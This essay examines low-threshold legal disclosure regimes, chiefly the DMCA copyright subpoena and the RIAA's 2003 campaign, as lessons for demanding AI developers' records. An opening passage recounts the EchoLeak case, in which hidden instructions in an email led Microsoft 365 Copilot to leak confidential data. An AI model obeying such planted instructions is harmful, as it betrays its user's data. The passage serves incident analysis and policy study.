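# Low-threshold compelled disclosure and its lessons for access to AI developer information

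## What low-threshold compelled disclosure means

Compelled disclosure means releasing information under legal pressure, when a person or public body demands a record and whoever has it must hand it over or face a penalty. Some demands must meet a high standard. Police officers who want to search an office, for example, normally have to persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime there. A low-threshold regime is a rule that compels disclosure, or lets someone demand it, with at most a formal statement and no proof of any claim. US law has several, including the copyright subpoena that a court clerk must sign, the subpoenas that federal agencies issue without going to a judge, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can request a federal agency's records without saying why. Whistleblower laws work differently, because an employee releases the records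 without the employer's agreement.

These rules are relevant to AI because outsiders can seldom judge a developer's conduct from public information. In 2025, security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which the researchers named EchoLeak, and public advisories described what had happened. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) tried to work out why the attack succeeded, but could do little more than list likely factors. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need detailed logs, the model's written reasoning, and the history of changes to Copilot's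 defences, none of which are public.

A right to demand such records would solve that problem, but disclosure can also cause harm. An AI office assistant's logs are full of other people's email, and a description of its defences helps attackers as well as investigators. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that details of safeguards can expose vulnerabilities and that details of internal use can reveal a company's working methods to rivals. Some requesters may also demand records only to cause expense and worry. Older disclosure laws have been used and abused for decades, so they are the best available evidence of how access to AI records might work in practice.

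### Requester, holder and subject

Every demand involves three roles. The requester demands the record, the holder has it, and the subject is the person or company it is about.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015) provides an example. The city's municipal code required hotel operators to record each guest's name and address, car and licence plate, dates of stay, room, rate and method of payment, to keep the records for 90 days, and to show them to any police officer who asked. The officer was the requester, the hotel was the holder, and the guest was the subject. An operator who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Although the demand went to the hotel, the guest risked a police officer learning where they had slept, on which nights and with how many companions.

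Motel operators, not guests, brought the lawsuit, and the appeals court that ruled for them reasoned that the register was the hotel's private property. Even after they won, a hotel could still choose to hand over its register, so a guest's protection depended on whether the hotel was willing to refuse.

AI records divide in the same way, though not evenly. A developer that receives a demand for its training data is both the holder and the subject of the records, so it has strong reasons to resist. If the demand is for a user's conversations, the developer is only the holder, and complying may well cost it less than contesting the demand.

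### How much a requester must show

The thresholds run roughly as follows, from lowest to highest.

| What the requester must show | Typical demand | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; no reason needed | FOIA request | Agency staff, who decide only what the law lets them withhold |
| A sworn belief | Copyright subpoena under section 512(h) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | A court clerk, who checks the papers |
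| Relevance to an agency's inquiry | Administrative subpoena | The agency; a judge if the holder refuses |
| A plausible lawsuit | Civil subpoena in a pending case | A lawyer or clerk issues it; a judge rules on the lawsuit and on objections |
| Probable cause | Search warrant | A judge, in advance |

In the second row, the clerk's role is what lawyers call ministerial, meaning the clerk must issue the order if the papers are in proper form, even if the claim seems hopeless. The TRAIN Act, a bill in Congress, would extend this design to AI training records.

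Ministerial issuance grew out of workload, not a finding that such demands were harmless. According to the committee notes to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 45. Subpoena*, judges once ordered each subpoena themselves. When this became a burden, courts adopted general orders that let clerks issue subpoenas on request. From 1948 clerks gave them out in blank, and the 1991 revision let lawyers sign their own. A 1946 amendment had already removed the need for a judge's permission before one kind of demand for documents, a requirement the committee called "unnecessary and oppressive on both counsel and court". These changes removed the judge's review of a demand before it went out but kept the judge's power to stop it afterwards.

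The order of the table's middle rows is debatable. A copyright owner must make a sworn statement, while an agency may act on mere curiosity, as the salt case below shows. The agency still belongs higher because Congress must have granted it the power, it can use that power only for the purposes Congress set, and a holder who refuses to disclose can usually make the agency justify its demand to a judge.

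### The ordinary civil subpoena

Unlike a clerk-signed copyright subpoena, a civil subpoena requires a pending lawsuit, and the threshold for getting one comes from that requirement. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the clerk must issue a subpoena, signed but otherwise blank, to any party who asks. The subpoena must include the case's title and number, and a party who uses it to demand documents must send notice and a copy to every other party before serving it. A defendant can also ask the judge to dismiss the lawsuit if the facts alleged in the complaint do not make the claim plausible.

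The holder can resist a subpoena with a written objection or a motion to quash, which asks the court to cancel it. The objection is due within 14 days or by the date for compliance, whichever comes first, and once it is made the requester gets nothing without a court order. A judge must cancel or modify a subpoena that allows too little time, reaches privileged material or imposes an undue burden. If the subpoena calls for trade secrets or confidential research, the judge may cancel or modify it, or may order disclosure on conditions if the requester shows a substantial need and the holder receives reasonable compensation. A lawyer who doesn't take reasonable steps to avoid undue burden faces a sanction, which can include paying the holder's lost earnings and legal fees.

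A judge may use the trade-secret ground to protect anyone "affected by" the subpoena, so a subject can invoke it too. However, the required notice goes to the parties to the case, so a subject who is not a party may hear of the demand too late or never.

### What courts ask of agencies

Agency subpoenas rest on separate statutes, and agencies can issue them without a pending lawsuit. The lenient test that courts apply to them took shape in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). The federal official who enforced minimum wages and working hours had demanded payroll records from two newspaper publishers, along with papers showing whether they did business across state lines. The publishers replied that the wage law did not cover them, and that a court had to settle this before they produced anything. One had a fair point on the facts, since an average of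 only 278 of its paper's more than 23,000 daily copies left New Jersey.

The publishers lost. The Court held that an agency needs no pending charge, because the purpose of its inquiry is to find out whether to bring one. Nor does it need the probable cause required for a warrant. Instead, a judge must find that Congress authorised the investigation, that its purpose is one Congress can pursue, and that the documents are relevant. The list of documents must also be specific and no longer than the inquiry requires. Justice Rutledge, who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that needless examination could be so expensive that it "eats up men's substance", and could turn into persecution. But he reasoned that the publishers' theory would have stopped most investigations before they began.

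Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court stretched the test further in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and an appeals court had backed the order. The companies filed reports to show that they had complied. A little over four years after that, the FTC, on its own initiative, demanded detailed new reports with prices and terms of sale going back to January 1944. It had no evidence that any company had resumed the banned practices and had, in Justice Jackson's words, "at most a suspicion, or let us say a curiosity".

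Two companies refused and called the demand a fishing expedition. Jackson assumed for the sake of argument that it was one, and upheld the demand anyway. He compared an agency to a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges and can investigate simply to reassure itself that nobody is breaking the law. He required only that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, the demand be "not too indefinite", and the information be "reasonably relevant". He relied on the fact that the holders were corporations, which cannot claim the same privacy as individuals. That reasoning applies well to an AI company's own papers but rather poorly to the user conversations it stores, because those involve the privacy of individuals.

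Jackson still set some limits on agencies' demands. Under his opinion, a company that finds a demand excessive should first ask the agency to narrow it, and should provide figures on what compliance would cost. The salt companies had done neither; they had disputed only the FTC's power to ask. Each company faced a fine of $100 a day while it refused, and an agency might let such fines accumulate while avoiding judicial review of its demand. Jackson did not settle what courts could do in such a case, but he was not prepared to say they would be powerless.

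### A chance to object first

The Los Angeles hotel owners faced a harsher version of that problem, since an officer could arrest them on the spot for refusing an inspection. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule in *Patel* by five votes to four. It ruled that a holder must have an opportunity for pre-compliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker examines the demand before the holder can be penalized for refusing it.

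This puts little burden on the requester. The review takes place only if the holder objects, and Justice Sotomayor, writing for the majority, expected objections to be rare because the grounds for quashing are so narrow. An officer in the field could fill in a simple subpoena form, again without probable cause, and could guard the register until the hearing if tampering seemed likely. Sotomayor cited a 2002 Justice Department report, which counted about 335 administrative subpoena powers across the federal executive branch, as evidence that such procedures are workable for government.

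Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the majority had missed the point of spot checks. In his view, criminals avoid motels that ask for identification, motels ask for it reliably only if police may inspect the register at any time, and inspecting one register is a small intrusion. The majority answered that any record-keeping rule raises the same worry about falsified entries, and that police could still make surprise inspections by getting a warrant without notifying the hotel.

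The ruling's reach is less clear. At the time, SCOTUSblog read it as a general rule for administrative searches, likely to force a re-examination of many government inspection programmes. Yet the majority called its holding narrow and left in place a looser standard for "closely regulated" industries. The Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years, and AI development is not one of them.

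*Patel* also leaves the threshold unchanged. A judge who reviews an agency's demand still applies the lenient tests of *Oklahoma Press* and *Morton Salt*, and a competently drafted demand will usually pass. The benefit is deterrence, because an officer who may have to explain a demand to a neutral reviewer has less freedom to use it for harassment. This protects the holder directly, but it protects the subject only if the holder objects.

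### The AI records at stake

Several kinds of developer information are in play, and different people want each.

- Training records show what material a company used to train a model. Copyright owners want them in order to learn whether their work is in there. Incident investigators have a use for them as well, since poisoned or misleading data can cause failures later. The data may include personal details of people who never dealt with the company.
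- Activity logs record what went into an AI system and what came out: the user's prompts, the web pages and messages it read, its written reasoning, its actions. They matter most to investigators and to anyone the system has harmed. Ezell and colleagues would put redacted logs in incident reports and have developers keep the complete ones for investigators.
- System documents and change logs describe how a company built a system and what it altered between versions. With them, regulators and investigators can check whether a recent update caused a failure. Competitors would like them too.
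- Details of internal use cover the models that a company runs on its own research, including how long they work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues argue that policymakers and outside auditors need this to judge risks that never show up in a public product.
- Safeguards, stress tests and internal rules interest the same overseers, and also a company's own board and safety staff. Of everything on this list, the detailed description of safeguards would be the most useful to an attacker.

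Much of this counts as safety records, meaning a developer's evaluations, incident files, risk assessments and logs that bear on whether its systems are safe. Sources define "AI incident" differently. Ezell and colleagues define it as an event in which the use of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, directly or indirectly causes harm. Other definitions include near misses.

A developer can voluntarily publish a report about all this, but outsiders can hardly tell whether it is accurate without access to the models and the systems around them. Charnock and colleagues concede this weakness in their own proposal. That weakness is the argument for a right to the underlying records, though such a right covers only records that exist. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that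 both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it.

Fear of disclosure may also reduce what companies record and report. Charnock and colleagues mention the risk that a company under pressure to publish will examine its own practices less closely so that it has nothing unflattering to report. Ezell and colleagues expect uncertainty about liability to discourage full incident reports. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech, association, reporting or record-keeping because they fear exposure. Both papers predict such effects among AI developers but don't measure them, which is another reason to look at regimes that have run long enough to leave evidence.

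Six questions bring out the differences between those regimes, and they apply equally to any proposal for AI records:

- Who may ask? It may be anybody, a class of private claimants, or a single agency.
- What must the requester show, and does anyone have to swear to it?
- Who checks the demand, and does the check come before the holder has to obey or only after a refusal?
- Who learns of the demand? Notice to the holder is unavoidable. Notice to the subject, early enough to object, is another matter.
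- What may the requester do with the record afterwards? A use limit might confine it to one lawsuit or forbid publication. Without one, the first disclosure may be the last point at which anybody has control.
- What does misuse cost the person who commits it? A lawyer who abuses a civil subpoena can end up paying the holder's legal fees, but that penalty depends on a judge hearing about the abuse.

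## The copyright subpoena that a court clerk must sign

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 adapted US copyright law to the internet. Copyright owners could often see that somebody was copying their work online but had no way to learn who it was. Section 512(h) lets an owner subpoena an internet company for that person's identity without suing anyone or persuading a judge. The TRAIN Act is modeled on this design. In 2003 the record industry used section 512(h) to obtain more than 1,500 subpoenas in under three months.

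### Three documents and a signature

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a copyright owner or an authorised agent can go to the clerk of any federal district court with three documents:

- A copy of a notice of infringement, the same kind that owners send to websites when they want material removed. It identifies the work and the copied material, gives a signature and contact details, and includes a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the copying is unauthorised.
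- A proposed subpoena, which the owner drafts.
- A sworn declaration that the owner wants the subpoena in order to identify an alleged infringer, and will use the information only to protect rights under US copyright law.

If the papers are in order, the clerk must "expeditiously issue and sign" the subpoena and return it to the owner, who delivers it to the service provider. The provider must then "expeditiously disclose" any information it has that is sufficient to identify the alleged infringer. The statute sets no deadline in days for either step. The provider must disclose the information despite any other law, and whether or not it responds to the infringement notice.

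The copyright owner does not need a pending lawsuit and never has to file one. No judge sees the request unless somebody objects, and section 512(h) does not require anyone to notify the subscriber. The usual subpoena rules apply as far as practicable, so a subscriber can file a motion to quash, but only after learning of the subpoena. One group of bloggers did object, in a case that law professor Eric Goldman discusses on his blog in *Court Orders Unmasking Subpoena of Alleged Infringers* (2021). Goldman could not tell how they had heard about the subpoena. He adds that these subpoenas rarely produce a court opinion because most services comply automatically.

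Section 512 gives users more protection against the mistaken removal of their material than against the mistaken disclosure of their names. To be fully protected from a user's legal claims over a removal, a host that removes material after a notice must promptly tell the user. The user can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. Section 512(h) has no matching procedure for names, and a user's anonymity cannot be restored after disclosure.

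### The bargain of 1998

Most of section 512 protects internet companies that meet its conditions from owing damages when customers infringe copyright through the companies' connections, temporary copies, storage or search links. The conditions include a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, and hosts must also remove material when they receive a proper notice.

The subpoena was part of what providers gave in return for the act's protection from liability. In a brief for the appeals that followed in 2003, the United States (2003) described it as the act's way of carrying out providers' duty to help copyright owners identify infringers. Cary Sherman, president of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body, told senators that providers had agreed to it during the 1998 negotiations. InternetNews' *Verizon, RIAA Trade Jabs at Senate Hearing* quotes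 his estimate that without the act's protection, providers could owe at least "hundreds of billions of dollars" for their customers' piracy. Senator Barbara Boxer, who had helped put the act together, gave the same account at a hearing recorded in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Privacy and Piracy* (2003). She thought providers that now refused to hand over names were breaking their word.

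That is a reasonable complaint against the providers, but it does not address the objection of subscribers, who lost some of their privacy in a deal between two industries. The deal became controversial because of peer-to-peer programs such as Napster and Kazaa, which appeared after Congress passed the act and let people copy files directly from one another's computers. When somebody shared songs this way, the provider had no copy on its servers to remove, so the main thing it could offer was the subscriber's name.

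### Suing "John Doe" instead

Copyright owners who cannot use section 512(h) have another way to identify an infringer, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, explains in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Respondent–Appellee CoxCom* (2024). The owner sues an unnamed "John Doe" and asks the judge for permission to gather evidence early. If the judge agrees, the owner sends the provider an ordinary civil subpoena for the subscriber's name.

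The provider still discloses the same information, but a judge reviews the request first and can attach conditions. Some judges have limited the demand to names and addresses, or required the provider to give subscribers enough time to object. Others have told the provider to send the names to the court under seal, so that a judge could review them before the copyright owner saw them.

EFF prefers this route, but its own brief shows how badly people have abused it. "Copyright trolls", owners who make more money from litigation than from their works, sue hundreds or thousands of John Does, obtain their names, and offer settlements priced just below the cost of a defence. By one count, such cases made up 58% of all federal copyright lawsuits in 2015, and researchers estimate that hundreds of thousands of US households have received a settlement demand. A troll can drop the claim when a target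 fights back, so judges seldom examine the weakest claims. Requiring a judge's permission first evidently doesn't stop a requester whose aim is the settlement. EFF argues that requiring only a clerk's signature would make the same business cheaper and remove the conditions.

### The campaign of 2003

The RIAA could see which songs a Kazaa user was offering and the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The D.C. Circuit (2003), the federal appeals court in Washington, explained that only the internet provider could match that address to a customer. One provider, Verizon, refused to identify a subscriber accused of downloading more than 600 songs in a day. In January 2003 a federal judge, John Bates, ordered Verizon to comply, and in June the appeals court made it hand over the name while its appeal continued.

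On June 25 the RIAA announced plans for thousands of lawsuits. By July 31 it had obtained at least 911 subpoenas, according to a letter from Senator Norm Coleman, chair of the investigations subcommittee (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 2003). The total passed 1,000 in August (InternetNews, *Senator Releases RIAA Subpoena Data*) and had reached more than 1,500 by September 9. On September 8 the RIAA filed its first 261 lawsuits, roughly one for every six subpoenas.

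A copyright owner may request a subpoena from any district court, so the RIAA could send requests about subscribers across the country to the court in Washington. Judges had originally passed subpoenas to clerks to reduce their own workload, but the RIAA's requests created so much paperwork that the court had to reassign clerks to process it. Coleman quoted the courts' administrative office as saying that the courthouse was "functioning more like a clearing house".

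### The industry's reasons

Mitch Bainwol, the RIAA's chief executive, told Coleman's subcommittee that US music revenue had fallen from $15 billion to $11 billion in four years, mainly because of piracy. He said three to five million people were illegally downloading music at any given moment. Mike Negra, who owned a small chain of shops in a Pennsylvania college town, expected to sell 70% less music than three years earlier. He had closed or sold most of his music stores and said "we just couldn't compete with free."

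Bainwol called the lawsuits a last resort. The industry had tried advertisements and press articles, and had sent file sharers warnings by instant message until Kazaa turned off the messaging function, but none of this changed much. After the RIAA announced that it would sue, the share of people who knew that such copying was illegal rose from about a third to about 60%, according to polling that Bainwol cited. The polling measured awareness, not how much people copied, but it supports his claim that enforcement reached people whom advertising had not.

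Speed and cost also mattered because there were millions of infringers. If the industry had needed a judge's permission for each name, it would have found it much harder to sue enough people to deter the rest. The quick procedure could even help the accused, because the RIAA could learn a name and offer a settlement before filing a lawsuit, whereas a John Doe case starts with one. Bainwol also played down the intrusion. The RIAA received a name, postal address, email address and phone number, and he said some providers were already selling this information to marketers.

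The RIAA insisted that it was pursuing only heavy sharers. Coleman doubted this because he had heard of subpoenas against people who shared as few as five songs, so he asked for copies of all the subpoenas. His subcommittee received more than 1,000 subpoena requests and examined a random sample of 42 in detail. The lightest user in the sample had offered about 600 songs and the heaviest more than 2,100.

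This is good evidence that the RIAA was mostly doing what it claimed, but there could have been exceptions. If 7% of the subpoenas had been aimed at light users, a sample of 42 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Coleman accepted the RIAA's claim but pointed out that the law did not require it to stay so selective. The policy was the RIAA's own, and other copyright owners did not have to follow it.

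### Naming the wrong person

An IP address can be traced to whoever pays for the connection, who may not have copied the music. Coleman's letter mentions people whose grandchildren or roommates had used their computers. Bob Barnes, a grandfather in Fresno, faced up to $45 million in penalties over some of his old favourite songs. The legal maximum was $150,000 a song, so 300 songs would reach that sum.

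The RIAA's best-known mistake was accusing Sarah Seabury Ward, a 66-year-old grandmother in Boston, of downloading more than 2,000 songs. InternetNews' *Brownback Questions RIAA’s Senate Testimony* reported that Ward used a Macintosh, which could not run the file-sharing program in question. The RIAA dropped the case in September 2003 and called this a "gesture of good faith". Its policy of pursuing only heavy sharers had not protected Ward, because the mistaken accusation attributed heavy sharing to her.

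Nobody seems to have worked out how many of the 1,500 subpoenas led to the wrong person. Ward's case became public because the RIAA sued her and her computer gave her an unusually clear defence. Others had strong reasons to settle whether or not they were to blame.

Lorraine Sullivan, a student in New York, described to the subcommittee how this worked. In August her cable company sent her a confusing letter about a subpoena. She called the RIAA and its lawyers but reached nobody, and the cable company's customer service told her not to worry. On September 9 she came home to four messages from reporters asking about the lawsuit against her. The RIAA told her that damages could range from $750 to $150,000 a song, and its representative asked whether she could borrow from her parents or use her credit cards. She had $1,500 and settled for $2,500, using donations from a website she set up to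 cover part of it.

Sullivan did not deny downloading music, though she said that roommates, relatives and subletters had also used her connection. She received a notice, which the law did not require, but it helped her little because she still did not know what was about to happen or how to respond. A notice is useful only if it tells the subject how to object and leaves enough time to do so.

### The providers resist

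Verizon first argued that section 512(h) covered only material stored on a provider's own servers, not music on a customer's computer. The RIAA replied that the section's plain terms applied to all service providers. Judge Bates rejected Verizon's argument. According to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Verizon then added constitutional objections, including one based on internet users' right to free speech.

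William Barr, Verizon's general counsel and a former US attorney general, told the Senate that the subpoena gave "truly breathtaking powers" to anyone who could claim to own a copyright or represent its owner. He said Congress had not given such powers even to the police or the security services, and had protected records of video rentals and cable viewing far better. The clerk's check would not stop someone who merely pretended to own a copyright. Another telephone company, SBC Communications, was also fighting the RIAA in court, according to a press release by Senator Sam Brownback quoted on the legal news site beSpacific.

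Verizon had a commercial interest in keeping its customers happy, and it had accepted the protections that came with the subpoena. Still, its refusal helped subscribers more than the procedure did, because most of them had no chance to object. Appeals courts eventually agreed that the subpoena does not apply to companies that only carry traffic, most recently the Ninth Circuit (2025) in a case about the cable company Cox.

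### Congress asks questions but leaves the law alone

In his first letter, Coleman accused the RIAA of a "shotgun" approach that could hurt innocent people. He asked what standard the RIAA applied before requesting a subpoena and how it protected people from mistakes. By the September hearing his tone had softened. He accepted that piracy was doing serious damage, but was still uneasy about the size of the penalties and about using the law "to threaten people into submission".

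At the same hearing Senator Carl Levin suggested telling subscribers when somebody sought a subpoena for their identity. He argued that this would be fair and might persuade people to stop voluntarily. Unlike a money launderer, a file sharer had nothing to move or hide. The rapper L.L. Cool J, testifying for the industry's side, thought notifying subscribers was a good idea. Bainwol offered only that the RIAA would warn people before suing them. By then it would already have their names, so the warning could help them avoid a lawsuit but not protect their anonymity.

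Brownback wanted to go further, with a bill that would have made copyright owners file a lawsuit before they could obtain a subscriber's identity. He cited Ward's case as proof that people needed a chance to rebut an accusation before disclosure. His colleagues gave the bill lukewarm support at best, and section 512(h) still requires neither a lawsuit nor notice to the subscriber. Because of the inquiries, the RIAA did have to show its subpoenas to a Senate subcommittee and defend its methods in public, but few smaller requesters would attract such attention.

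### What a false statement costs

The required documents give less protection against mistaken accusations than their formality suggests. In the infringement notice, the penalty of perjury covers only the claim that the sender is authorised to act for the copyright owner, not the statement that the copying is unauthorised, which is the one most likely to be wrong. The separate sworn declaration concerns the requester's purpose and future use of the name, so an honest requester can swear to it and still accuse the wrong person.

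Section 512(f) makes anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing liable for damages and legal fees, but it does not cover honest mistakes, even careless ones. The victim must also have been harmed because a provider relied on the false statement to remove, block or restore material; disclosing a subscriber's name does not count. In a peer-to-peer case the provider had nothing to remove, so the section offered no remedy for a false accusation that led only to a subscriber being identified.

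There seem to be no published figures on how often courts have punished false statements in these requests. A low number would be weak evidence that false statements are rare, because someone who never learns of a subpoena cannot complain about it.

The promise to use the name only for copyright purposes has also been hard to enforce. Goldman warned in 2021 that a requester could get an unmasked critic fired or shame them publicly without involving a court. He saw no practical way to enforce the promise and could not think of anyone who had tried. The court in the bloggers' case nevertheless treated it as sufficient protection against misuse.

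A ruling in February 2026 gave the sworn declaration some force. The Japanese publisher Shueisha had used a subpoena to pursue the operator of a pirated manga site, and wanted permission to use the information in lawsuits abroad. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Subpoenas Can’t Be Used for Foreign Piracy Lawsuits, Court Rules* describes how Judge Thomas Hixson refused because the declaration covered only US copyright claims. He could rule on this use because Shueisha had argued for it openly. A requester who quietly passed a name to an employer or a newspaper would be much harder to catch.

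### Use today

Nobody appears to publish a yearly count of section 512(h) subpoenas, and court opinions are a poor guide to their number because few requests lead to one. The closest source to current data is TorrentFreak's October 2025 report, *Manga Pirate Site Operator Fails to Dodge DMCA Subpoena Over Cloudflare Cache*. It describes copyright owners as frequent users of the subpoena and says that Cloudflare, a company that helps websites run faster and resist attacks, has been a target dozens of times in recent years.

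The customer details that Cloudflare hands over are not always accurate, but the subpoena can lead a site to close before anyone reads them. The large piracy site Mangajikan shut down within days of Shueisha obtaining one, a quick and cheap success for a publisher facing mass piracy. Copyright holders can put the same pressure on people who copy in order to criticise. In 2026 a New York court let the Jehovah's Witnesses use the subpoena to unmask an online critic. *Court Greenlights Jehovah’s Witnesses’ Unmasking of Online Critic* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, treats the result as a sign of how easily religious institutions could misuse the subpoena.

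## How courts narrowed the copyright subpoena

Courts have narrowed section 512(h) in two ways. Three federal appeals courts have ruled that, under the statute's wording, copyright owners cannot use it against a company that only carries internet traffic. This limit covers every subscriber of such a company, which shields most people who share files from their own computers. Trial judges have also blocked subpoenas against people who copied something in order to criticise it. This protection depends on what the person posted and why, and it has mostly helped people who had somebody to argue for them in court.

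### Nothing to take down

Verizon had lost twice in the district court before the D.C. Circuit reversed both orders on December 19, 2003. The decision depended on the infringement notice that a copyright owner must file with the clerk. Chief Judge Ginsburg (2003) explained in *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. v. Verizon Internet Services, Inc.* that a valid notice has to identify material for the provider to remove or block. The songs that a Kazaa user shared were on that user's own computer, so Verizon could not remove or block them. The RIAA therefore could not send Verizon a valid notice, and without one the clerk had no authority to issue a subpoena.

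The RIAA made three arguments to get around this. It first argued that Verizon could block access to the songs by closing the subscriber's account. But another part of section 512 lists blocking material and closing an account as separate remedies, so Ginsburg concluded that Congress considered them different. The RIAA also pointed out that a notice need only include "substantially" the required information. According to the congressional reports of 1998, that word allows for minor errors such as a misspelled name or an old area code. The RIAA's notices had a more serious defect, because they identified nothing that Verizon could remove. Finally, the RIAA relied on the act's broad definition of a service provider, which includes companies that only carry traffic. Ginsburg said this argument "borders upon the silly", since a subpoena needs a valid notice no matter who counts as a provider.

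After the ruling, copyright owners could still subpoena companies that hosted material, stored temporary copies of it or provided search links to it, because Ginsburg agreed with the RIAA that the same notice applies to all three. He did not decide Verizon's constitutional arguments that a court cannot issue a subpoena without a real dispute before it and that the procedure gives anonymous speakers too little protection.

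The decision came too late for some subscribers. PBS (2003) reported that after Verizon lost in the district court, it had identified dozens of other customers at the music industry's request.

### Charter and the clerk's signature

The same thing happened on a larger scale at Charter Communications, a cable company. The RIAA had found 93 Charter subscribers who together were offering more than 100,000 songs, and a court clerk in Missouri issued it subpoenas covering about 200 people. In November 2003 a district judge ordered Charter to comply. Charter appealed, but neither that judge nor the appeals court paused the order, so the company handed over the names and addresses.

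In January 2005 the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for that region, adopted Ginsburg's reasoning by two votes to one and held that the subpoenas were invalid. *In re: Charter Communications, Inc.* (Bye, 2005) noted that nothing had prevented the RIAA from using the information in the meantime, a period of more than a year. The court sent the case back for the district judge to order the RIAA to return the information, keep no record of it and stop using it. Such an order can prevent further use, but it can't erase what people at the RIAA already know or undo a settlement.

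Bye also raised two other questions without deciding them. He suggested that Congress might be taking over the court's power when it makes a clerk issue a subpoena, since a subpoena carries that power. He also said Charter had at least a plausible argument that a subpoena requires an existing case.

Judge Diana Murphy, who dissented, thought the constitutional objection was misplaced. She reasoned that a clerk with no discretion does not exercise judicial power, and that the court uses its power only when someone asks a judge to quash or enforce the subpoena. She listed other laws that have clerks issue subpoenas without a judge or a lawsuit, including those on election disputes, patent contests and railway arbitration, and found no record of a court striking one down. Her examples make the objection look rather weak. Still, no appeals court seems to have settled it, so opponents could raise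 it against any new law that has clerks issue subpoenas.

### One objection among 29 Cox subscribers

The Cox case shows that a favourable ruling may do little for the people named in a subpoena. Capstone Studios, which co-owns the 2022 film *Fall*, found 29 Cox IP addresses that seemed to be sharing it through BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system. A clerk in Hawaii issued a subpoena on April 13, 2023. Cox notified the subscribers and asked them to tell the court if they objected.

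One subscriber objected, writing that he had not downloaded the film and that the subpoena had made him realise his Wi-Fi had no password, so anyone could have used it. Cox gave Capstone the identities of the other 28, who did not object.

A magistrate judge, who handles preliminary matters for the district court, treated the letter as a motion to quash. Capstone replied that the man had given no legal reason to cancel the subpoena. The magistrate judge then found that the clerk should never have issued the subpoena because Cox had only provided the connections, a reason neither side had raised. Cox did not take part in the case until after that finding.

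Capstone appealed with new technical arguments. Its expert said that a provider could block access to infringing files without cutting off the customer, either by refusing to carry traffic to a particular IP address or by closing the ports that BitTorrent commonly uses. Judge Christen (2025), in *In re: Subpoena of Internet Subscribers of Cox Communications*, answered that this would stop only Cox's customers from reaching the files. Capstone also claimed that Cox "linked" users to pirated material by giving them IP addresses, which would make Cox similar to a search engine. Christen replied that, by this logic, every internet provider would link its customers to everything online.

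The Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2025, 28 months after the clerk issued the subpoena. By then Capstone had 28 of the identities and had withdrawn its request for the last one. EFF welcomed the decision and said that internet providers could now discard such subpoenas. Doing so would protect subscribers much better than expecting each of them to write to a court. But two appeals courts had already rejected the same kind of subpoena by 2023, which gave Cox good grounds to refuse, and it still complied.

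### The copyright owners' reply

Copyright owners think these cases misread the law. In a brief against Verizon, the RIAA said that an owner who finds pirated material online cannot know whether it is on a provider's server or a home computer, but that the provider can easily look up the customer's name in either case. When the industry asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the RIAA (2004) argued that the D.C. Circuit had in effect repealed the solution Congress had chosen. The Court declined to hear it, as Samson notes in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Verizon Internet Services*.

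As Judge Murphy pointed out in her *Charter* dissent, a company that has no pirated song to delete can still help by naming the customer. She thought the majority had let such companies keep their legal protection without helping copyright owners in return. This is slightly overstated, because the companies must still have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, though cutting off a customer doesn't tell the copyright owner whom to sue.

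Murphy also argued from the statute's text, which describes the material in a notice as either infringing or "the subject of infringing activity", and then mentions removing or blocking it. She read the "or" as creating two categories, and thought that only material in the second had to be removable. Christen rejected that reading in *Cox* because Congress would have had no sensible reason to require removal in one case and not the other.

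The owners' practical complaint is harder to dismiss. Capstone said that filing John Doe lawsuits against thousands of subscribers was unworkable. Ginsburg and Christen both expressed sympathy for copyright owners but said that any remedy had to come from Congress, which has not provided one so far.

These rulings oddly give more privacy to somebody who shares a whole film from a home computer than to a critic who posts a few seconds of it on YouTube. Section 512(h) does not reach the person sharing the film, because the internet provider stores nothing. It does reach the critic, because YouTube stores the clip, so critics need a different defence.

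### Tests for unmasking a speaker

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, though not copyright infringement. The usual test in New York for separating the two comes from the record industry's own lawsuits. A district judge set it out in *Sony Music v. Does 1–40* (2004), and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, adopted it in *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010). Judges weigh five factors:

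- how concrete the claim of infringement is
- how specific the request for information is
- whether the copyright owner could get the information another way
- whether the owner needs it to pursue the claim
- how much privacy the user could reasonably expect

In ordinary file-sharing cases, these factors usually favour disclosure. A person who shares hundreds of complete songs has little basis for claiming the copying was lawful, and the copyright owner can't sue without the person's name.

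The first factor matters much more when the user is a critic, because fair use allows some copying without permission for purposes such as criticism, research and news reporting. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the person used, and the effect on its market. They are more likely to find a use fair if it is "transformative", meaning it adds a new purpose or message. If the use was fair, it did not infringe copyright, so the owner has no claim for the subpoena to support.

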